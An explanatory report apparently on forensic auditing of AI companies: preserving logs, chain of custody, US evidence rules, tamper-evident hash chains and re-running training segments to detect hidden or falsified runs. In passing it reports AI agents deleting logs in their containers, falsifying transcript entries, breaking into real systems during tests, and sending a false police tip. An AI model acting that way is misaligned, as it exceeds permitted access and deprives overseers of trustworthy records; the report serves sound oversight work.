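For the unlisted variant, the auditor should therefore look for a second kind of evidence about each of the four people. A laptop sign-in helps somewhat, but people lend laptops as well as badges. Messages in which Employee 3 discusses the variant's answers would be much stronger evidence that Employee 3 had used it.

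### Records that nobody read

Google had a record of Ding's activity long before it understood what he was doing. The indictment states that the company logged employees' file transfers and that both software and human analysts looked for suspicious activity. It alleges that Ding uploaded more than 500 files of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed a later set of uploads in December 2023 and questioned him. It found the earlier uploads, the oldest of them made 19 months before, only when it searched his network history at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company.

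Anthropic has had similar difficulties with transcripts. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 of them for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, and reported three incidents. The September assessment explains that this search used AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. The missed transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR, contained a fourth incident, from January.

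The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents is a small sample for testing a search. A search that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Because the first scan looked for signs of internet access, it would also probably miss an employee using an unlisted variant for ordinary office work.

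A less serious set of cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a token, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

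Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). A simple log would not have raised an alarm, because submitting a form is normal on a website. A person or another model had to read what Claude had written to identify it as false.

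Anthropic acknowledged in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had ended. An auditor should therefore ask who reads each log, what share they read and what they do when they find something. Gomez and colleagues include similar questions in their proposal for auditing a company's systems. Their audits would test in live use whether the logs capture the relevant interactions. A company's statement that its monitoring found no misuse is weak evidence against any kind of misuse that nobody was looking for.

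### Staff and user privacy

The records in this section can reveal a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. An identity log shows when employees start work and where they travel. Transcripts may contain a customer's medical questions or an employee's complaint about a manager. Deleting transcripts early protects users' privacy but removes the best evidence of what a model did for them.

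An auditor can reduce the intrusion by searching for the unlisted model before reading any transcripts. The search needs only file names, server names, times and accounts, and the company can replace people's names with codes, as long as each person has the same code in every log. After identifying T-17, the auditor can ask for the transcripts of about 1,500 requests, leaving out the nightly questions. These would include no customer conversations, because customers could not reach that server. To check whether the released model favours the executive, the auditor can question it directly instead of reading what customers asked. A company can also keep the log of accounts and models for longer than the transcripts, though the auditor would then learn that somebody had used a model but not why.

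Gomez and colleagues list other ways to control what auditors see, including different levels of access, a secure room for reading sensitive material, and limits on how long access lasts. These controls protect both the company's secrets and people's privacy, so an auditor who is refused access should ask which of the two is the reason. If it is privacy, removing names may be enough.

The person who made the allegation needs protection too. That employee may have learned of the variant by opening the routing rule, and the log of who viewed the rule would include their name. If the auditor asks for the records of four named people on one server, the staff who run the search may guess who complained. Asking for every account's entries for all of April would make it harder to guess, but it would also give the auditor data about thousands of uninvolved people. If names are replaced by codes and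 no text is included, the wider request is probably better.

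## How must records be collected and kept so that findings can be trusted?

Suppose the auditor in the invented case reports that server T-17 loaded an unlisted model on 2 April. The company's lawyer can ask where the log came from, who has held it since and whether anyone has changed it. The auditor answers with a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. This history can show that nobody changed the log after it was collected, but not that the log is true, since someone may have falsified it before then.

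Police forces have faced the same problem with seized phones and hard drives for decades. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), covers the early stages of the work. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), written for the US government's standards institute, NIST, gives more practical advice on storage.

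### From preservation notice to analysis

The auditor begins with a preservation notice, a written request that the company stop deleting certain records. The notice should go to someone who can turn off automatic deletion. To protect the employee who complained, it should name systems and dates instead of suspects, and it should include other systems besides T-17.

Next, the auditor maps the company's systems, noting what each one records, who administers it and when its oldest entries will be deleted. The auditor first collects the records closest to deletion. If the auditor arrives on 3 June and a storage log keeps entries for 90 days, the entries for 14 March will be deleted on 12 June. A log that keeps entries for only 60 days has already lost those for 2 April.

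The auditor copies the records or watches a company engineer do it. ISO/IEC calls copying "acquisition" and uses "collection" only for taking physical items, such as a laptop, but most people use "collection" for both. Whoever makes the copy should save the exact query, the account that ran it and the time, so that others can see whether default settings, such as Slurm's, left anything out.

The auditor hashes the copy as soon as it is made. Guttman and colleagues point out that someone could change evidence before it is hashed, or change it later, hash it again and overwrite the old hash. To prevent overwriting, the auditor keeps the hash where nobody with access to the evidence can alter it. Emailing it to someone outside the investigation can be enough. The auditor should use a current method such as SHA-256, because someone can prepare two versions of a file that share a hash under the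 older MD5 and SHA-1. Hashing each block of a very large file separately also helps, because the rest of the file remains usable if a disk error later damages one block.

A custody log records each of these actions. For the log of who read the stored weights, it might begin like this:

| Time (UTC) | Action | People | Start of hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 10:05 | Exported the storage log from 5 March onwards | Auditor 1, with a company engineer watching | 7c1e |
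| 3 June, 10:31 | Emailed the hash to the auditor's office and the company's lawyer | Auditor 1 | 7c1e |
| 3 June, 11:10 | Sealed one copy and made another to work on | Auditors 1 and 2 | 7c1e |
| 5 June, 09:20 | Removed scheduled backups from the working copy with script 4 | Auditor 2 | b80a |

The last hash differs because Auditor 2 changed the working copy. This does no harm, since anyone can run script 4 on the sealed copy and check that the result has that last hash. The change would be a serious problem if the auditor had only one copy. Guttman and colleagues add that a copy with a matching hash is identical to the original, so the auditor doesn't have to treat the original as better evidence.

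Auditors should document how they analyse records as well as how they collect them. Under ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence* (2015), investigators should record enough for someone independent to scrutinise their work. According to NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), two examiners may find different parts of the relevant information because there are often several ways to search for it. The auditor should therefore keep a record of every search, including those that found nothing.

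Analysis by an AI model is harder to repeat, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. The auditor should save the model's version, the instructions it was given and all its answers. The company that runs the model may also withdraw it, so the auditor should check by hand the passages an important finding depends on.

### Who ran the query?

The claims an auditor can honestly make depend on how they obtained the record. In the invented case, five accounts sent requests to T-17 while it was serving the unlisted model. The auditor could have learned this in several ways.

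| How the auditor learned it | What the auditor can claim | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company sent a result | The company told us there were five accounts | The query, the data and the result |
| A company engineer ran the auditor's query while the auditor watched | This query returned five accounts on 3 June | That the engineer was searching the real log, and all of it |
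| The auditor ran the query | We ran this query and found five accounts | That the auditor's login could see every entry |
| The auditor copied the whole log and searched the copy | The log contained five accounts when we copied it | That the log was complete and genuine at that point |

The investigation at OpenAI used more than one of these arrangements. According to METR, the copied storage area contained about 20 million files and folders, and the investigators worked directly with only the 1.2 million message-board entries. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest, and they concluded that it did not look like deliberate communication. That conclusion depends more on OpenAI than their message counts do, because they could repeat the counts themselves.

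An auditor sometimes does better working with a company engineer, who may know that a log changed format in April or that a column called "user" contains team names. It works well for the engineer to explain the system and the auditor to write and run the query. The auditor can also sign in at an agreed time and check that the query finds the entry this creates, though this tests only how the log works now.

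### What AI companies make difficult

The ISO/IEC standard is much better suited to a seized laptop than to a computing cluster. IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), notes that the standard covers traditional computers and storage rather than cloud computing. Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2024) argue in *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* that cloud systems need new methods, partly because customers share machines and can create new computing resources quickly. AI companies face these problems as well as others specific to their work.

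The training data may be too large to copy. Copying five petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 46 days. Instead, the company's machines can hash the data in place. A thousand machines that each read one gigabyte a second would finish in less than an hour and a half. The list of hashes for ten million files would take up about 320 megabytes, so the auditor could easily take it away.

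Because the company owns the machines, the auditor should supply the hashing program and then check some files independently. If 1% of the hashes on the list were wrong, a random check of 300 files would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If someone later disputes what the executive dataset contained, the company can produce the files and anyone can compare their hashes with the list. If the company deletes the files, the auditor can't make this comparison, though the list would still show which ones were missing.

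Some systems change while the auditor is copying them. If an export of the scheduler's database takes six hours, one part may list a job as running and another may list it as finished. A snapshot, a frozen view of a system at one moment, avoids this. The company can lock the snapshot against changes and deletion until an agreed date. Guttman and colleagues suggest splitting the key to seized cryptocurrency so no single person can move it. An auditor and a company could likewise split the key that unlocks a snapshot.

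Some logs expire before the parties can agree on a notice. If the company can't extend the retention period, it can run a query every night and save the query, its output and a hash of both. This preserves only the data the query was written to select. It is better to prepare before there is an allegation, which ISO/IEC calls forensic readiness. For example, a company could routinely copy its identity and gateway logs to separate storage and keep them for a year.

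A company has good reason not to let a copy of its model weights leave the building. The auditor can hash the weights on site, load them on an isolated machine and leave with only the hashes, the test questions and the answers. The company should keep the checkpoint sealed so that another auditor can repeat the tests. Both sides also need to agree on how to unseal it, or it will be as inaccessible as the research model that OpenAI encrypted.

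AI agents may also have permission to change the systems the auditor is examining. An agent that tidies up old files could accidentally delete evidence. In the OpenAI incident, METR found that some agents tried to delete logs inside their own containers, the isolated environments where they ran. Other agents realised that the record that mattered was elsewhere.

Before taking a snapshot, the company should therefore withdraw the agents' permission to write to those systems and record which agents are still running. In the longer term, it can send a copy of each log entry to a system that no agent can change. The auditor's own analysis agents should have access only to working copies. If the agents had administrator rights before the auditor arrived, as they did before OpenAI made the late copy of the message board, the auditor has to report that as a limit on the evidence.

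### What would a US court accept?

An auditor who finds a secret model may well end up in a lawsuit, though many AI audits will never reach a court. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers evidence must show enough for a court to find that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets them do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. For the T-17 log, a company engineer might explain how the server writes entries and how the company tests it.

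Under Rule 902, a written certificate can take the place of that witness. Rule 902(13) applies to records that an electronic system generates, such as the log itself, and Rule 902(14) applies to copied data. A matching hash is the usual way to show that the copy is exact. Joseph explains in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that a 902(13) certificate takes the same form as one for ordinary business records, but the person offering the record does not have to prove that it meets the business-records test.

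A qualified person has to sign the certificate. An auditor who made the copy can certify the copy, but probably doesn't know the company's logging system well enough to certify how it produced the log. So the auditor should ask the engineer responsible for that system for a certificate during the visit, before the engineer changes jobs or hires a lawyer. Even with a certificate, the other side can argue that the entries are false or incomplete.

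These rules may change because of AI. A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard courts apply to expert witnesses, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The responsible committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) did not recommend adopting the rule yet, and in June the Standing Committee sent the proposal back for more study. An auditor who used a model to sort thousands of transcripts should still be ready to show how often the model was wrong.

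The committee has also drafted, but not approved, a rule on deepfakes (convincing forgeries made with AI). As described in the committee's May 2026 agenda, it would require anyone who challenges an item as a deepfake to first provide some evidence that it is one. Lawyers are also debating whether to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes the criticism that the rule confuses a record's authenticity with its reliability, and a warning that abolishing it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate. For now, auditors can do little except keep records good enough to satisfy the rules whether or not they change.

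### The New York Times inspection

A copyright lawsuit is the closest public example of outsiders searching an AI company's training data under controlled conditions. The New York Times and the Daily News sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. In autumn 2024, OpenAI agreed to provide two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on real ones) so the publishers' lawyers could search the data for those articles. The lawyers and their experts spent more than 150 hours searching after 1 November, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*.

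The publishers' lawyers said that OpenAI engineers erased all the search data on one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. The publishers said they could not use the recovered data to work out where OpenAI had used their articles. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, put the loss at a week's worth of search results, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. The publishers did not allege that OpenAI erased the data on purpose.

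OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had deleted evidence. They said the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, and that the change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. They saw no reason to think any files had been lost.

Both sides agreed that folder structure and file names had disappeared from a machine OpenAI ran, though they disagreed about who was at fault. The publishers apparently had no other usable copy of their search results. A nightly export to the publishers' own storage would have limited the loss to about a day's work, and OpenAI could have checked each export for confidential data. A snapshot before the settings change would also have helped. An auditor who works on a company's machines should ask for both, even if relations are friendly.

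The parties then fought over a different set of records, ChatGPT's answers to its users. In January 2025, the Times asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of them. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and disproportionate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). The court issued a broad preservation order on 13 May. OpenAI argued in an objection dated 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

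That autumn, the court ended the general duty to preserve new conversations. In January 2026, a judge upheld a separate order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The lawsuit was still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance. An auditor will usually need far less than the publishers asked for. A notice covering a few internal systems for three months is much harder to object to than one covering every user.

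### The auditor's copies are also a target

An auditor who visits several AI companies can hold secrets from all of them. The auditor may also have evidence against people who would like to see it. Thieves might therefore find it easier to attack the auditor than the companies.

METR has published its rules for protecting confidential information, as they stood in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate that model can see its outputs. Staff avoid confirming that they don't have access to a model, because an outsider could then work out by elimination which models they can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

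METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a web application that a model had largely written. A fault in the application silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, according to METR (2026), though the developer had given METR the credits for free.

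METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use very large amounts of computing and the key had no spending limit. The separation between projects probably prevented a much worse loss, since the researcher had no access to sensitive data. But METR's controls on its own systems did not protect a key that someone had put on a personal server.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database search tool on a public website. A bug in the tool made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been in that database. METR took the tool offline while it responded to the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually found.

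METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and extended its logging. These are sensible changes, but the misplaced outputs are especially relevant to forensic auditors, who may make many working copies of the same log. Saving one copy in the wrong folder could expose the log's contents even if access to the original is restricted.

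The safest approach is for the auditor to copy less material. Guttman and colleagues warn that removing information from a copied disk is generally infeasible and that anonymization can often be reversed, so the auditor should exclude unnecessary personal data before copying. They recommend storing the copied data without an internet connection, giving each person a separate login and keeping a log of who opens what.

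An auditor could leave all the records with the company and take only their hashes. This would protect the company's secrets well, but if the company later lost the files, the auditor could not produce the records behind the findings. Keeping a sealed copy with a neutral custodian, such as a court or a specialist storage firm, would reduce that risk, as long as the company and the auditor agreed in advance on who could open it.

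## How can an auditor detect missing, altered or invented records?

A matching hash cannot reveal changes made before the auditor copied a record. If someone changed the scheduler's log on 1 May and the auditor hashed a copy on 3 June, the copy would still match its hash.

Four different things can go wrong with a record before collection.

| Problem | Example from the invented case | Where the auditor might notice it |
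|---|---|---|
| Never made | Nobody wrote down who approved the 14 March run | Other systems that recorded the same run for a different reason |
| Deleted | Someone removed the run from the scheduler's database | A skipped job number, an old backup, or saved weights with no job to explain them |
| Altered | Someone changed the run's project name in April | A copy from March that still has the old name |
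| Invented | Someone wrote a safety test plan in June and dated it 1 March | Nothing else from March mentions the plan |

Missing records are less suspicious than invented ones, because companies often fail to write down approvals and delete old records to save space. People rarely invent a document by accident, although an engineer who types up notes of a March meeting in June might innocently put the March date at the top. An AI agent may also have falsified a record, since METR found that agents had falsified entries in some of the OpenAI transcripts.

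### Comparing systems that different people run

The main test for all four problems is reconciliation. The investigators at OpenAI compared two systems. An auditor looking for a secret training run can compare many more, because a single run leaves traces all over a company. For the run on 14 March, they might include these:

| Record | Who usually runs the system | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
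| Commits | Engineers | The code and settings, from 12 March |
| Code reviews | Engineers, often on another company's service | A colleague's comments on the change |
| Scheduler | Cluster team | 256 GPUs in use for 39 hours |
| Storage | Infrastructure team | Checkpoints saved during those 39 hours |
| Chat | IT department | Messages from people who were watching the run |
| Purchasing | Finance department | Payments for data, rented chips or replacement parts |
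| Building entry | Security staff | Who was in the office |

The auditor puts the entries on one timeline and looks for any that can't all be true. If the scheduler shows that a job ended at 23:00 on 15 March, but storage shows that the same job saved a checkpoint at 11:00 on 17 March, then either one of the times is wrong or a different job saved the checkpoint.

An auditor has to compare the records in both directions. Suppose the scheduler lists 200 fine-tuning jobs in March, and storage holds checkpoints from 190 jobs, 186 of which are on the list. The 14 listed jobs without checkpoints probably crashed early, or somebody deleted their files. The checkpoints from the four unlisted jobs matter more, because some machine must have produced those weights. An auditor who started only from the scheduler's list would miss them.

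Agreement between two records is little evidence that they are accurate if one is a copy of the other. For example, a project dashboard may get its figures from the scheduler, so it will repeat any mistake or false entry there. Agreement is also weaker evidence if one person could have changed both records. The auditor should ask who has administrator rights over each system and compare records from systems with no administrator in common. Records held by another company, such as a cloud provider's invoices, are better still.

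Some mismatches are normal, because one system may use Universal Time and another local time, and people change teams, names and laptops. Before drawing conclusions about the 14 March run, the auditor could reconcile 30 runs that nobody has complained about to learn which mismatches are normal at the company. Building entry is usually the weakest of the seven records, because engineers can start a run from home.

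### What real training leaves behind

Large training runs often go wrong, and the failures are difficult to invent convincingly. Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 GPUs and released its engineers' logbook. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes the logbook as the full record of the day-to-day training process. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the run, the logbook is 114 pages long and the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

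*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in those two months. The team replaced more than 100 machines and estimated that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and making smaller adjustments to the weights. They once tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

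The run needed about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, and each GPU performed up to 147 trillion a second. At that speed, 992 GPUs would have finished in about 34 days, but training took 63. Crashes, restarts, slower stretches and repeated work therefore took up the equivalent of about 29 days, and a record showing 34 days without them would have been much less believable.

Honest records can also contradict each other. According to the reference page, different sources give 992 or 1,024 GPUs for this run and a duration of 56 or 63 days, though the run plainly took place. A contradiction therefore doesn't by itself show that a record was forged.

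*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, including 148 caused by faulty GPUs, 72 by the GPUs' memory, 54 by software bugs and 35 by network switches or cables. A single memory failure might leave an error message from the machine, a stopped job and a new one in the scheduler, a dip in the building's power use, a repair ticket and an order for a new part.

The step count in the training log should also jump backwards after a crash. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* explains that a restarted job returns to its last checkpoint and loses any later work. If a job saved a checkpoint at step 12,000 and crashed at step 12,400, the next job should begin at step 12,000 and repeat 400 steps. Later software at the same laboratory could save a job's progress before deliberately stopping it, so not every restart has this pattern.

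Someone faking the records of a training run the size of Llama 3's would need hundreds of these sets of traces, in systems that different teams control, all consistent about which machine failed and when. A language model could quickly write a plausible logbook, but the repair tickets, power readings and supplier's invoices would still have to match it.

Auditors need recent figures to know how many interruptions are normal. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is roughly nine a day, about the same as for Llama 3 on half as many GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. It makes more sense to compare a suspicious run with others on the same cluster in the same month than with a well-known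 run from 2024 such as Llama 3.

This test is of little use for small jobs. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 256 GPUs for 39 hours would have about a one-in-five chance of any interruption. The auditor should therefore expect the record of the 14 March run to show no interruptions.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A company can make its records much easier to trust by preparing in advance. For example, it can keep an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let ordinary users edit or delete old ones. An administrator may still be able to get around this restriction.

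Linked hashes make such a change visible. The system computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find that the hashes no longer match from entry 500 onwards. Deleting an entry from the middle has the same effect.

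Someone who controls the whole log could replace all the later hashes too, so the company has to send the latest hash somewhere outside its control, such as a timestamping service, a public ledger or the auditor's office. If the company does this every hour, any change to an older entry will conflict with a hash that outsiders already hold. The outsiders don't need to see the log, and the hash doesn't reveal what is in it.

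A hash tree does a similar job for large collections. The system hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To show that one entry out of a million belongs to the tree, the company needs to provide only about 20 other hashes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed using such a tree for training, so that a checker could decide afterwards which steps to examine.

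An entry can still be false with all of this in place. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes reinforcement learning experiments with a hash chain for every training event and an exact replay of what happened in the practice environment. Even with both, the paper claims only that nobody altered the stored record afterwards and that the events in it can be reproduced. It does not claim that the stated training procedure produced the record, or that the logging program faithfully recorded what happened.

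These methods also detect only changes made after a company installs them. If the invented company sets up linked hashes on 1 May and imports its old logs, the chain can show that nobody has changed the March entries since 1 May. To check an allegation about March itself, an auditor must still rely on whatever copies survive from that time, such as backups, emailed reports and code on engineers' laptops.

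Old copies of code are especially useful because Git links each commit to the one before. If an engineer's copy from April has different identifiers for the same March commits than the current repository, somebody has rewritten the history since. This alone doesn't prove wrongdoing, because some teams routinely tidy their commits before sharing them.

### How experts exposed backdated documents

In a London court case about who created Bitcoin, experts examined a large number of doubtful records. Craig Wright claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, and produced documents that seemed to show early work on it. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) asked the High Court to rule that he was not Nakamoto. After a six-week trial, Mr Justice Mellor agreed with COPA and found that Wright had committed forgery "on a grand scale" (Wortley, 2024, *COPA v Wright*).

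The High Court's main judgment, *COPA -v- Wright* (2024), is dated 20 May. The separate 150-page *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024) deals with the disputed documents. The judge found every allegation of forgery proved, and Wright's experts often agreed with COPA's experts.

One disputed item was a copy of a computer's hard drive, which Wright said had not changed since 31 October 2007. Experts for both sides agreed that someone had edited it between 17 and 19 September 2023. More than 165,000 files on it belonged to the computer's original user account, but 71 of the documents Wright relied on, including all those that supported his claim, came from a different account. The drive also contained a kind of log that its 2007 operating system did not produce. The judge concluded that Wright had added the documents himself, shortly after receiving a critical report from COPA's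 expert.

The accounting records are a closer parallel to an AI company's logs. Wright directed his expert to a database with an entry dated August 2008. COPA's expert produced a log of the order in which someone had made the entries, which showed that they were backdated. Experts on both sides agreed that the entries dated from May and June 2023. Wright blamed software updates, but the judge pointed out that an update would have affected all the entries in the same way.

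Wright also said that his former solicitors had taken screenshots of some other accounts before 6 March 2020, using a login they had received in late 2019. The solicitors told the court that they had not received the login until 9 March 2020. This is a simple example of reconciliation, in which a date from another firm contradicted Wright's story. The judge found that Wright then forged an email during the trial to support that story.

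In each of these examples, the experts relied on conflicts between records rather than on how a document looked. They also had many documents to compare and plenty of time, though Wright made their work harder by refusing to let COPA inspect the devices his original documents came from. An AI auditor with a two-week visit and a folder of exported spreadsheets would be in a weaker position, because an export leaves out much of what these experts used. The auditor should ask for access to the original system whenever a record is in doubt. We can't tell from this case how often forgery succeeds, because nobody counts the forgeries that experts miss.

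### Re-running part of a training run

Unlike Wright's documents, training records describe work that an auditor can partly repeat, though repeating all of it is unrealistic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that full repetition would need as much computing as the original training, and that a developer would probably refuse to hand over the data and weights.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a sample instead. They were mainly thinking of disputes over who had trained a model, but the method suits an audit too:

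1. During training, the company regularly saves a checkpoint. It also records which examples were in each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings.
2. The auditor later loads one checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next one.
3. The auditor measures how far the resulting weights are from the ones the company saved. If the distance is small enough, the segment passes.

The auditor also has to check the weights the run started from. They should be random or come from an earlier model with its own training records. Otherwise, the run's records could be accurate and still leave out an earlier stage of training.

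Passing the check shows only that a checkpoint is plausible. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different sets of weights could be close enough to pass. Other researchers have since defeated some of these schemes.

#### Why the results differ slightly

Even an honestly recorded segment of training may not repeat exactly. Computers round numbers to a limited precision as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The correct answer is 0.002. One model of NVIDIA GPU gives 0.0020, but another gives 0 because it loses the small numbers when adding them to the large one. Differences like this can build up over a training run.

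A program called Hawkeye can reproduce NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, as long as the auditor knows which GPU did the original work. It succeeded in every test across three generations of GPU. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes some alternatives. A company can fix the order of operations so that different GPUs give identical results, or record how the computer rounded certain numbers. Both methods must be set up before the run starts. Auditors can also accept small differences within limits worked out for each operation.

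A mismatch might also come from a broken chip. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and finding the cause sometimes took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly became enormous. To find such machines, Meta repeats short stretches of training in a way that should give identical results and looks for the machine whose results differ. A large AI company may therefore already have some of the software an auditor needs.

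#### Was this the data?

Jia and colleagues wanted to show that someone had done the work of training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to check whether the company used the data it declared, which matters more to an auditor. Their method computes the random starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the dataset. Changing one example completely changes the order, so it is very difficult for the company to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

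They also found that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and that this effect fades as training continues. An auditor can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data the model was supposedly trained on just before that point. If the model does no better on this sample than on text it has never seen, it probably wasn't trained on that data. Testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

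This test can't detect extra data, because the auditor doesn't know what text to try, but re-running a segment can. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, re-running detected when an extra 5% of the data in a segment came from a different source. The 14 March run is similar, with 5% of its examples about the executive, though fine-tuning might give different results. The method can miss small additions. A serious limit is that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, because the data doesn't exist until the model attempts its tasks.

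#### How many segments should the auditor check?

The chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the fraction of segments that are false and *k* is the number the auditor picks at random. The same formula applies to finding faulty training episodes.

| False segments | 10 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
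| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

The formula assumes that every false segment fails when the auditor checks it. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula by training about 2,700 very small networks and inventing part of the record for some of them. Statistical tests of the reported figures barely distinguished the invented records from honest ones. Re-running ten segments worked much better. When 30% of a record was false, only 2 to 4% of the records passed. When 10% was false, 31 to 49% passed, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. Most of the excess seems to have been due to chance in which segments were selected.

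These networks had at most 500,000 weights, and the researchers tried only one way of inventing a record, so the results may be too optimistic about catching a determined forger at a large company. Nguyen and colleagues also stress that the company must commit to its records, for example by depositing hashes of them with an outsider, before it knows which segments the auditor will choose. The auditor should check that each segment begins with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the model under examination.

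Re-running segments takes a reasonable amount of computing time if much of the record is false. Suppose a company divided the main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model into 1,000 equal segments. Each would take about 980 GPU-hours to re-run, so 60 checks would take about 59,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the original computing time. But if only one segment was false, the auditor would have to re-run 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

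An auditor who samples from the records cannot select a run that is missing from them. If the invented company had left out the 14 March run, the auditor could re-run every declared segment and all of them would pass. To find a missing run, the auditor has to go back to the released model's ancestry, the computing ledger and the access logs.

### What does a gap prove?

Like uncommitted code, a missing record is stronger evidence of concealment at a company where such gaps are rare. Suppose the script for the 14 March job is missing, and the auditor had put the chance that someone was hiding the run at 10%. The auditor guesses that scripts would be missing for 60% of hidden runs. If they are missing for 10% of ordinary runs, the gap raises the chance of concealment to 40%. If they are missing for half of ordinary runs, the chance rises only to about 12%.

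These percentages are rough because the auditor can measure the rate for ordinary runs but has to guess the rate for hidden ones. They also don't show that careless companies deserve less suspicion, because an auditor can rule out less from those companies' records.

Some records are meant to be temporary. Meta's tool for diagnosing Llama 3 kept details of communication between GPUs in a fixed amount of space, where new entries replaced the oldest. The later system that Salpekar and colleagues describe holds similar data temporarily in each machine's memory. If an auditor asks for this data three months later, its absence isn't evidence that the company concealed it.

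A deletion is more suspicious if it affected only the disputed run, broke the company's own deletion schedule or came soon after a complaint. A deletion after a preservation notice needs a particularly good explanation, though it can still be an accident, as with the lost folders in the New York Times case. The auditor should also find out whether the person who deleted the record knew about the allegation.

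Interviews can help to separate these causes, mainly by giving the auditor claims to check. A sensible first step is to ask the people who run the storage system how deletion normally works, without mentioning the gap. The auditor can then ask the engineer to describe the whole week before asking about the missing files. Speaking to people separately makes them less likely to adjust their memories to fit one another's.

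Suppose the engineer says that storage was nearly full on 20 April, so they ran a script that deleted old folders. If that is true, storage readings from that day should show little free space, and other projects should have lost folders too. If storage was half empty and only the 14 March folder disappeared, the explanation is wrong. The judge tested Wright's account of the software updates similarly, by asking what else would have happened if it were true.

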